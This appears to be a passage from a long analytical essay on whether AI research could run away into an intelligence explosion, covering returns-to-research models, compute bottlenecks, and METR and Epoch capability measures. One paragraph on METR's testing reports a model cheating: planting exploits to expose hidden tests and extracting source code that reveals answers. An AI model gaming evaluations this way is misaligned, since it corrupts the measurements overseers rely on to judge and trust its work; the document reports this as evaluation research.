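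This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from the structure of the task. But Benthall shows only that resistance becomes infinite at the limits, and a system far below them might improve a great deal before they slowed it much. A system could also buy hardware and run experiments, as Bostrom assumed it would. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organization Forethought takes another approach and compares the pace of progress in AI software with the growth in the research effort behind it.

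### What evolution paid for brains

Yudkowsky calls the missing quantity returns on cognitive reinvestment. He distinguishes three possible outcomes, by analogy with the neutron count in Fermi's pile. In a "fizzle", the gains from each round of reinvestment are too small to sustain the next. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", one system improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

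His model of the fizzle uses logarithmic returns, so w units of mental work yield an improvement of log w. If w is 1,000, the improvement is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the total work to 1,006.908 and the improvement to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. As in Felten's loop, the improvement is added to the work rather than multiplying it.

Yudkowsky's evidence against such poor returns comes from human evolution. The ancestral genus *Australopithecus* appeared about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million years later, and *Homo sapiens* about 1.6 million years after that. Brain volume rose from roughly 450 cubic centimetres to 900 and then to 1,350. If the second increase had been ten times as hard as the first, it would have taken about 20 million years. He adds that people have never been able to use their gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons,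 so an AI that could do both should grow faster than human civilization has.

The evolutionary record is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring recalcitrance separately from the feedback. Natural selection doesn't work better when the animals it shapes become cleverer, so the design effort stayed roughly constant while intelligence rose. But the record is very crude. Cleverer ancestors lived in more demanding societies, which may have strengthened selection for intelligence, and nobody has a unit for comparing the two steps. Thorstad's complaint about sampling also applies, since both steps lie below the human level and the argument is about what happens above it. Yudkowsky calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The record does count against the idea that better minds always take exponentially more effort to design, but it can't show how far above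 the human level the good returns continue.

### Science as a loop that already exists

The AI researcher François Chollet drew the opposite lesson from human history in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes its main conclusions. Chollet argues that civilization is already a self-improving system, because science produces tools and knowledge that help scientists do more science. He thinks its progress has been roughly linear even though the effort has grown exponentially. He suggests that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although far more people were working on it in the later period. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet says he sees the same pattern in every field he knows.

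Crivello disagrees and thinks that civilization has "already gone exponential". Chollet and Crivello can't settle this without a measure of scientific progress, and any such measure has the same problem of scale as Elo ratings. Even if Chollet is right about the pace, linear progress from exponential effort doesn't by itself rule out a runaway.

His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. In a clip from AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. If he is right, civilization would be the best available test of a loop, because it includes universities, factories and every other constraint that a model might leave out.

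But by Chollet's reasoning, the human brain may be what has kept progress slow, since it is the part of the loop that has hardly changed in the history of science. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* makes the related point that simulating more people and running them faster would speed up discovery even if they were only of average ability. Other bottlenecks would remain, such as experiments and construction, and Chollet could be right that one of them would soon limit progress instead. How much growth would come first depends on the kind of research, so a general argument about civilization can't answer that question.

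### Fast dogs and the human level

Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, collected six objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Two of them are diminishing returns and fundamental limits to intelligence. A third is that speed is not the same as intelligence. Walsh's example is a dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought much faster. The example is correct, but the argument from speed concerns fast machines that can already do the work of human engineers.

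Walsh also objects that human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason for a runaway to begin when machines reach it. Chalmers can agree, and he allows that a less intelligent system might start the process if it could improve itself. The human level matters because people currently design the machines, and a machine has to match them at this job before it can replace them. A machine might reach that point while remaining much worse than people at other things.

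According to Walsh, many people also confuse being good at a task with being good at improving at it. This objection is close to Thorstad's distinction between intelligence and design ability, and it is the most serious of the six. Chess programs became far stronger than any human player without learning to write better chess programs. Chalmers's fallback answers the objection only if G is the ability to improve AI systems, and then he needs evidence about that ability in particular.

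Walsh's last objection comes from complexity theory. For some problems, even exponential growth in computing power is not enough to find an exact solution, and other problems have no general method for solving them. But human engineers face the same obstacles and make progress with approximate solutions. The objection would be stronger if someone could show that designing a better AI system required exact solutions to such problems.

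### An explosion seen from inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asked what a pure explosion of speed would look like. If Solomonoff's loop ran inside a simulated society, its engineers would double the speed of the computers that run them after every two years of their own work. Growth would be hyperbolic on an outside clock, with infinitely many doublings in four years. Each doubling would still take two years on the residents' clock, so they would measure exponential growth and no finite-time singularity.

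Hutter suspected that neither outsiders nor residents would see an explosion. Outsiders would soon be unable to follow what was happening, and residents might notice nothing if everything around them sped up equally. Chalmers replied that he was more inclined to think both would notice, because the process would probably affect the outside world and residents would probably have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with, perhaps a chip factory. After six doublings, residents would be thinking 64 times as fast as at the start, so an order that took a month to arrive would take more than five years of their own time.

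## The efficiency and reach of AI research as the variable

One can model a runaway in AI research without measuring intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Suppose AI systems can already do the research as well as people can, and let A be the amount of research they do per unit of computing power. When better software halves the computing power that one artificial researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so A doubles.

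If C is the computing power that a developer sets aside for research, the amount of AI labour is C times A. This product takes the place of the human researchers L in Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the usual dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β, so A becomes infinite in finite time if λ is greater than β. Aghion, Jones and Jones's model of research machines has the same exponent, but those machines had to be built. Here a better program is enough, so the feedback loop doesn't have to wait for new chip factories or power stations.

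Writers on this loop usually state the condition in terms of *returns to research*, r, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort grows at a steady rate n, ideas grow at λn/β, so r equals λ/β and the threshold is r = 1. If λ is 1, r is about 5 for the chip industry, where β is about 0.2, and about one third for the whole economy, where β is about 3.

Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a loop would be an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because the researchers multiply without getting cleverer. He regards the model as roughly a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That is reasonable, provided AI can do all of the research to begin with.

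### A fizzle and a runaway

In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example on each side of the threshold. At first, the available computing power can run only one AI researcher. It writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same hardware can then run two researchers, then four, then eight.

In the fizzle, each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last: 2, 6, 18. The workforce only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the runaway, each doubling requires one and a half times as many papers as the last: 2, 3, 4.5. The doublings then take 2, 1.5 and just over 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the long run, r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the runaway.

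The table gives the pace for other values of r, with λ as 1 and a first doubling that takes a month.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 14 months | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | Never |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8 months | 23 months |
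| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 4.8 months | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

Near the threshold, a thousandfold rise in efficiency takes about a year whether r is slightly above or below it. The equation has a singularity if r is 1.07 but not if it is 0.9, yet people would experience the growth to a thousand times as many researchers in much the same way. Their experience would be enormously different if r were 0.5 instead of 0.9, although neither value produces a singularity.

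The table also leaves out the time it takes to train each new model. If that time could not fall below some minimum, there would be no singularity. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, developers could train a system with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

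### Measuring the returns

When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from human research, before any AI system takes over the work. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's estimates for five fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a new estimate for computer vision and adds one for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several of these estimates with their ranges.

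| Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer vision, newer estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | |
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |

Most of the central values of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The inputs are also hard to measure. Studies usually measure research effort by the number of researchers, which ignores changes in their skill and in the computing power each one has. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and get an r of 4. They advise readers to take this "with an especially large grain of salt", and the caution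 is warranted because most programmers don't do research on algorithms.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. They allow up to a doubling of r because better training combines with other improvements, such as better scaffolds and faster output. They allow perhaps another doubling because new abilities add to research in ways that measures of efficiency miss. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would be fixed, whereas it grew quickly in the historical record. The estimate makes a runaway credible but leaves its pace very uncertain. On the assumptions of the table above, a thousandfold rise takes 85 years if r is 0.5 and a little over three months if r is 2.

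### How fast efficiency grows

Much of the uncertainty about r comes from uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard was falling by about two-thirds a year, so that efficiency tripled annually. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the growth at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50, and a researcher at MIRI put it between 16 and 60. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10, the last from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026).

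These differences change r considerably. If research effort triples every year, r is 1.0 when efficiency also triples, 1.6 when it grows sixfold, 2.1 when it grows tenfold, and between 2.5 and 3.7 at the MIRI researcher's rates. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, efficiency does not grow and r is zero.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figures of 3.5 and 10 cover the whole process of building a model, including improvements made after pretraining. Other estimates use the price of running a model that reaches a fixed test score. Prices have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, but they also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Hans Gundlach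 and colleagues found an efficiency gain of about threefold a year for models that anyone can download.

In another study, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the amount of computing power contributed a factor of about 2,700. That leaves a factor of only 2.6, or about 9% a year, for improvements that would help equally at any scale.

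A loop in which AI systems improve AI research could stall if computing power is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to the level that the available hardware can exploit. If hardware stopped growing at that point, ability would stop growing too, however much research the AI systems did. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading, that people found algorithms suited to ever larger machines because those were the machines they were building. With hardware fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms suited to the machines they had. The historical record doesn't show how many such algorithms there are.

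### Efficiency and reach

The loop described so far starts with AI that can do all of the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption. He objects that treating research as a single pool of labour implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It would also imply that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

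Tadepalli divides research into tasks instead. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks. He assumes the tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. In his main case, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. Nordhaus used the same measure for computers and other inputs.

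Greater efficiency alone cannot drive a singularity, because the tasks that only humans can do limit total research output. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and its labour becomes practically free. Human researchers can then concentrate on the other half, but if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, total output never exceeds 5.9 times what they could produce without AI. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. Raising it further requires AI that can do a larger share of the tasks.

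Capability alone can't drive a singularity. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do more kinds of task but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same artificial labour over more tasks. Research output can't exceed the work of 2,000 people, even if AI could do every task. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of artificial researchers. With a fixed population, progress eventually slows because new ideas get harder to find, as they do in Jones's model.

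To make this exact, Tadepalli uses A for the general level of AI technology. A 1% rise in A makes AI η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, an explosion requires two returns to be above 1:

- efficiency returns: λη/β
- capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling imposed by the human tasks doubles for the same doubling of research. The lower of the two determines long-run growth, so a large surplus of capability can't make up for efficiency that grows too slowly.

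### A result close to the threshold

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86 a year. (These are continuous rates, equivalent to multiplying by about 2.5 and 2.4 each year.) The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He estimates the capability returns by combining the growth in the length of task that AI can complete with an estimate of how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. The result is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

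Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from the ranges he considered consistent with published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the sets. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on a simplified model.

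Tadepalli's firmer finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, since it gave the lower returns in 80% of the draws. The capability figure of 3.45 is less secure than it appears, because the median of the draws is only 2.01. It also depends on a particular shape for the distribution of long tasks, which he fitted to the 15 sample tasks that took people more than four hours. When he included tasks that took more than one hour, the estimate of how much remaining work each gain in task length would automate fell by more than half.

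The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from prices. The rest is split equally among estimates for language-model training, image recognition, and improvements that work equally well at any scale. The price estimate alone would give returns of 1.36, and the scale-independent estimate alone would give 0.1. Counting the computing power spent on experiments as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill also did, would raise the growth of effort to about 1.15 a year and lower the main result from 1.07 to 0.80. Because several defensible choices would put the result above the threshold and several would put it below, the fact that it falls just above is not informative.

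In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model depends on several strong assumptions:

- The responses of efficiency and capability to better technology, η and μ, stay constant however advanced AI becomes.
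- The number of people and the computing power that runs AI researchers are fixed.
- People always keep some tasks, so AI never automates research completely.
- Neither experiments nor training runs can become a bottleneck.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the last assumption leaves out one of the biggest possible obstacles. The model also leaves out a possible accelerator, because a system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that task.

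### Can thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the obstacle that Tadepalli leaves out, which is that AI research needs computing power to test ideas. More or better thinking might replace some of the tests, for instance by identifying the few experiments worth running. If it can't, a fixed supply of computing power will limit progress however many artificial researchers there are.

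In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether growth runs away depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, growth runs away when λ is greater than β, as before. If it is below 1, a runaway requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. A fixed team of human researchers could then produce a runaway without any AI, which they find fairly implausible.

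They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as computing got cheaper relative to wages. When they counted all research computing equally, the elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that if the relative price of computing halves, a company uses about six times as much of it per employee. Their other version assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so each experiment gets more expensive as the models grow. That version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

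The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data, 27 yearly observations from four companies, are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year. An error in the ratio that was the same for every company and year would not affect the elasticity, but the ratio may well have changed. If it had not, every company could always have run the same number of large experiments, and the second version would have almost no variation in experiments from which to estimate the elasticity.

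The disagreement is about which experiments are useful. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments, because each one needs less computing power. They also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the effective size of the largest models in the same proportion, so the number of experiments at that size stays the same. Both arguments are correct, so better algorithms allow more useful experiments only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, without having to match the largest models.

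An elasticity below 1 need not mean that progress stops soon. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. If the two inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 would at most double the speed, and an elasticity of zero would not increase it at all. All three elasticities are too low for runaway growth, but a thirtyfold speed-up would fit two and a half years of progress into a month, at least at first.

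### The strength of the loop today

The conditions so far describe where a loop ends up once AI does most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would speed up even if the number of researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. To test for this, they multiply three responses: how strongly efficiency responds to research effort, AI ability to efficiency, and research effort to AI ability. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

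They set the response of efficiency to effort at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute, or its efficiency, grows by a factor of 2.7. The product is therefore above 1 if each additional point raises research effort by about 15%.

The measured effect appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and note that labour is only one part of research.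 They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion, too, depends on how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and the engineers' estimate would exceed it. The estimate equals the threshold when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year. In the conclusion's favor, the true gain in research is probably well below fourfold, and effort may be growing much faster now that AI does some of the work. The conclusion seems more likely right than wrong, but a measurement of efficiency growth could overturn it.

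It is also compatible with Tadepalli's result. A loop can be weak today because AI still does little of the research, yet have returns that would make it run away later. The reverse is also possible. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until it can improve that part no further. Suppose two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double. A few months of accelerating progress would therefore be poor evidence of a runaway.

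### What would make r a law

A stable r would meet Woodward's standard. It would imply, for example, that a one-off doubling of effort eventually leaves efficiency 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been. At r = 1.07, that is a factor of 2.1.

A constant r could not be a universal law, however. Eth and Davidson expect a limit on what software can achieve with fixed hardware, and r must fall to zero at that limit. It also differs between fields, from 0.83 for chess programs to 3.5 for logic puzzles, so we can't assume that a value from one field holds in another. At best, r is like the stiffness of a spring, which differs from spring to spring and is constant only over a certain range.

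The main difficulty is that the number of researchers, their computing power and the training efficiency of language models all grew roughly exponentially between 2012 and 2023. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff therefore gives a steady number even if computing power caused most of the gain. Moore's law and Wright's law were hard to tell apart for the same reason. The range of the data is less of a problem, since efficiency doubled about sixteen times over those years and a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings. A longer record would not help if all three quantities kept growing exponentially.

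Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure each team's progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but companies could compare them with what happened when budgets changed. To show that r is stable in the way a runaway requires, the relation between research inputs and progress would have to hold with computing power fixed and with AI systems doing work that people used to do.

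The shift from human to AI labour may soon test whether r is stable. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this greatly increased research effort and r is stable, efficiency should rise well above its old trend. If efficiency doesn't rise that much, either the extra AI labour adds little to research or r is lower than it was when people did the work. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much OpenAI spends on AI labour, experiments and staff, and no company has published those figures in enough detail.

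## Benchmark scores and task length as the variable

Researchers have to infer training efficiency from prices, staff numbers and retrained models, but they can measure what AI systems can do more directly, by giving them tasks. Two such measures dominate discussion of the pace of AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates their time horizons, and Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Tadepalli used time horizons as an input to a model of AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues used the index. Either measure could also be a candidate for the quantity that drives a singularity, if a rise in it makes the next rise come sooner.

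### How METR builds the time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

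probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, and b determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. If b is 1, the model's 80% time horizon is h/4.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, though people often take it for the length of time the system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since they could be divided among a thousand people. The professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. A 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. On tasks of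 about GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How Epoch AI combines the tests

Epoch's index uses nearly the same curve but doesn't require timing people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which assigns every model an ability C and every test a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the test is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a varies by test. No model has a score on every test, but enough models have tests in common for a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 150.

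As with Elo ratings, equal gains on this index multiply a model's odds of answering correctly by equal factors. If a gain takes a model from 50% to 73% correct on a test, its odds rise from even to about 2.7 to 1. The same gain again takes it to 88%. The zero is arbitrary on both scales, so a percentage rise in the index is not meaningful.

### Twenty-four points or sixty-one times

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Between the two, the index rose 24.2 points, from 125.8 to 150.0. In the January table from METR (2026), the 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or about 61-fold. That is 5.9 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4 index points. The same progress can therefore be described as a gain of 10 index points a year, which sounds steady, or as a doubling of the time horizon every five months, which sounds explosive.

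Most of this follows from the formulas. METR's curve depends on the logarithm of h in the same way that Epoch's depends on C, but METR publishes h and Epoch publishes C. If METR instead published the number of doublings from one minute to the horizon, GPT-4 would score 1.8 and GPT-5 would score 7.7, and METR's chart would show a roughly straight line on a linear axis.

The conversion between the two measures is only approximate. METR's margins of error for the two horizons allow a rate of about 3 to 6 points per doubling. A later correction, which METR described in March 2026, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the rate would be 4.3. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that others have found about 5 points per doubling of the 80% horizon.

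Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, much as Ord does, that AI ability has no interval scale, on which each additional unit would mean the same amount of improvement. The horizon has an advantage over the index because minutes have a fixed size and a real zero, so a doubling of task length is well defined. But this doesn't show that going from two minutes to four takes the same gain in ability as going from two hours to four.

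In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, linear growth of the index means p = 0, or no feedback. The same history measured by the horizon means p = 1, the boundary of runaway growth. We can't tell from either value whether there is a feedback loop, because developers were also spending more and more on training throughout this period, and exponentially growing outside inputs could produce either trend.

### Doubling times and the break in 2024

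The doubling time depends heavily on which models one includes. The table uses METR's January estimates and extends each from GPT-5's 214 minutes to a working month of 167 hours.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.0 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.0 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.3 years |

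Counting from GPT-5's release, the first row puts a one-month horizon in August 2028 and the last puts it in December 2026.

Changing the tasks also changes the trend. The January table used a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170, with more long ones. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. The revision cut the original GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, the range where human times matter most.

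*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected if the errors are similar for short and long tasks, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. If METR hired stronger people for harder tasks, the errors could change the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

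The index also began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The acceleration came at about the time developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

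This counts against the simplest law one might propose, that ability grows at a constant rate in calendar time. It doesn't establish a runaway in its place. On a hyperbola the growth rate would have gone on rising, whereas the index has risen by a roughly constant 14 to 15 points a year since the break. METR also compared curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbola or a straight line did. (That comparison includes little of the faster period, so on its own it is weak evidence about what has happened since.)

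METR's and Epoch's lines are trends that relate ability to the date, and the trend has already changed once because developers changed what they were doing. There may still be a single law that relates ability to money, computing power and training methods, and the trend may have changed in 2024 because those inputs did. Such a law could pass Woodward's test, but the lines can't show whether it exists because they relate ability only to the date.

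### Past sixteen hours

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Locating the 50% point requires tasks on both sides of it, and METR has very few tasks long enough for the strongest models to fail, so a small change in the analysis can move the estimate a long way. This is why the March correction affected recent models more than older ones.

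The horizon also depends heavily on whether runs in which the model cheats count as failures. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

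*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update to the chart, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. It also reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

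These results matter for a loop because choosing what to investigate is part of research. They show that judgement is behind, though it may still be improving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already looked beyond software, at fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends there, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

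### What an infinite horizon would mean

If the time horizon did go to infinity on some date, the probability of success in METR's formula would be 100% for tasks of any length. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord imagines that METR could write unlimited tasks and employ immortal people to time them. Even then, he argues, an infinite horizon would mean only that the system did one kind of task with perfect reliability. It might still be unable to learn continually, learn from a few examples, or be creative. Another system might do much harder tasks with much less computing power.

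Epoch's formula has the same property. The expected score reaches 100% only when C is infinite, so a model that answered every question in every test correctly would have no finite ability on this scale. Epoch can postpone this by adding harder tests. But a vertical line on either chart would show that the tests had become too easy for the model, and other evidence would be needed to tell whether anything else was happening.

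Ord also questioned whether a longer horizon would shorten the next round of improvement. The best reply is that longer horizons would let AI take over more of the research, which might shorten the rounds indirectly. That depends on how work inside AI companies changes as AI becomes more capable, and the companies have begun to publish figures on this.

### Shares of research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's ratings of its own work, made using its own models.

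A share can't pass 100%, so even one that has risen 26-fold in six months must eventually level off. At the same exponential rate, this one would pass 100% within eleven weeks. If the odds grow steadily instead, the share reaches about 92% in February 2027 and then flattens out. The trend in such a series is therefore little help in predicting whether progress will run away.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If research tasks had to be done one after another and Claude finished its 26% instantly, the research would take 26% less time and the pace would rise by 35%. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because the work it leads may not be what limits progress.

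OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds OpenAI's caution that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. OpenAI's specialists also said the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people.

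Naam thinks such data refute the famous charts. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting index scores into METR horizons gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Some gap is unsurprising, because an expert working in a familiar field can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. A fixed gap would only delay when agents can handle real tasks of a given length. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

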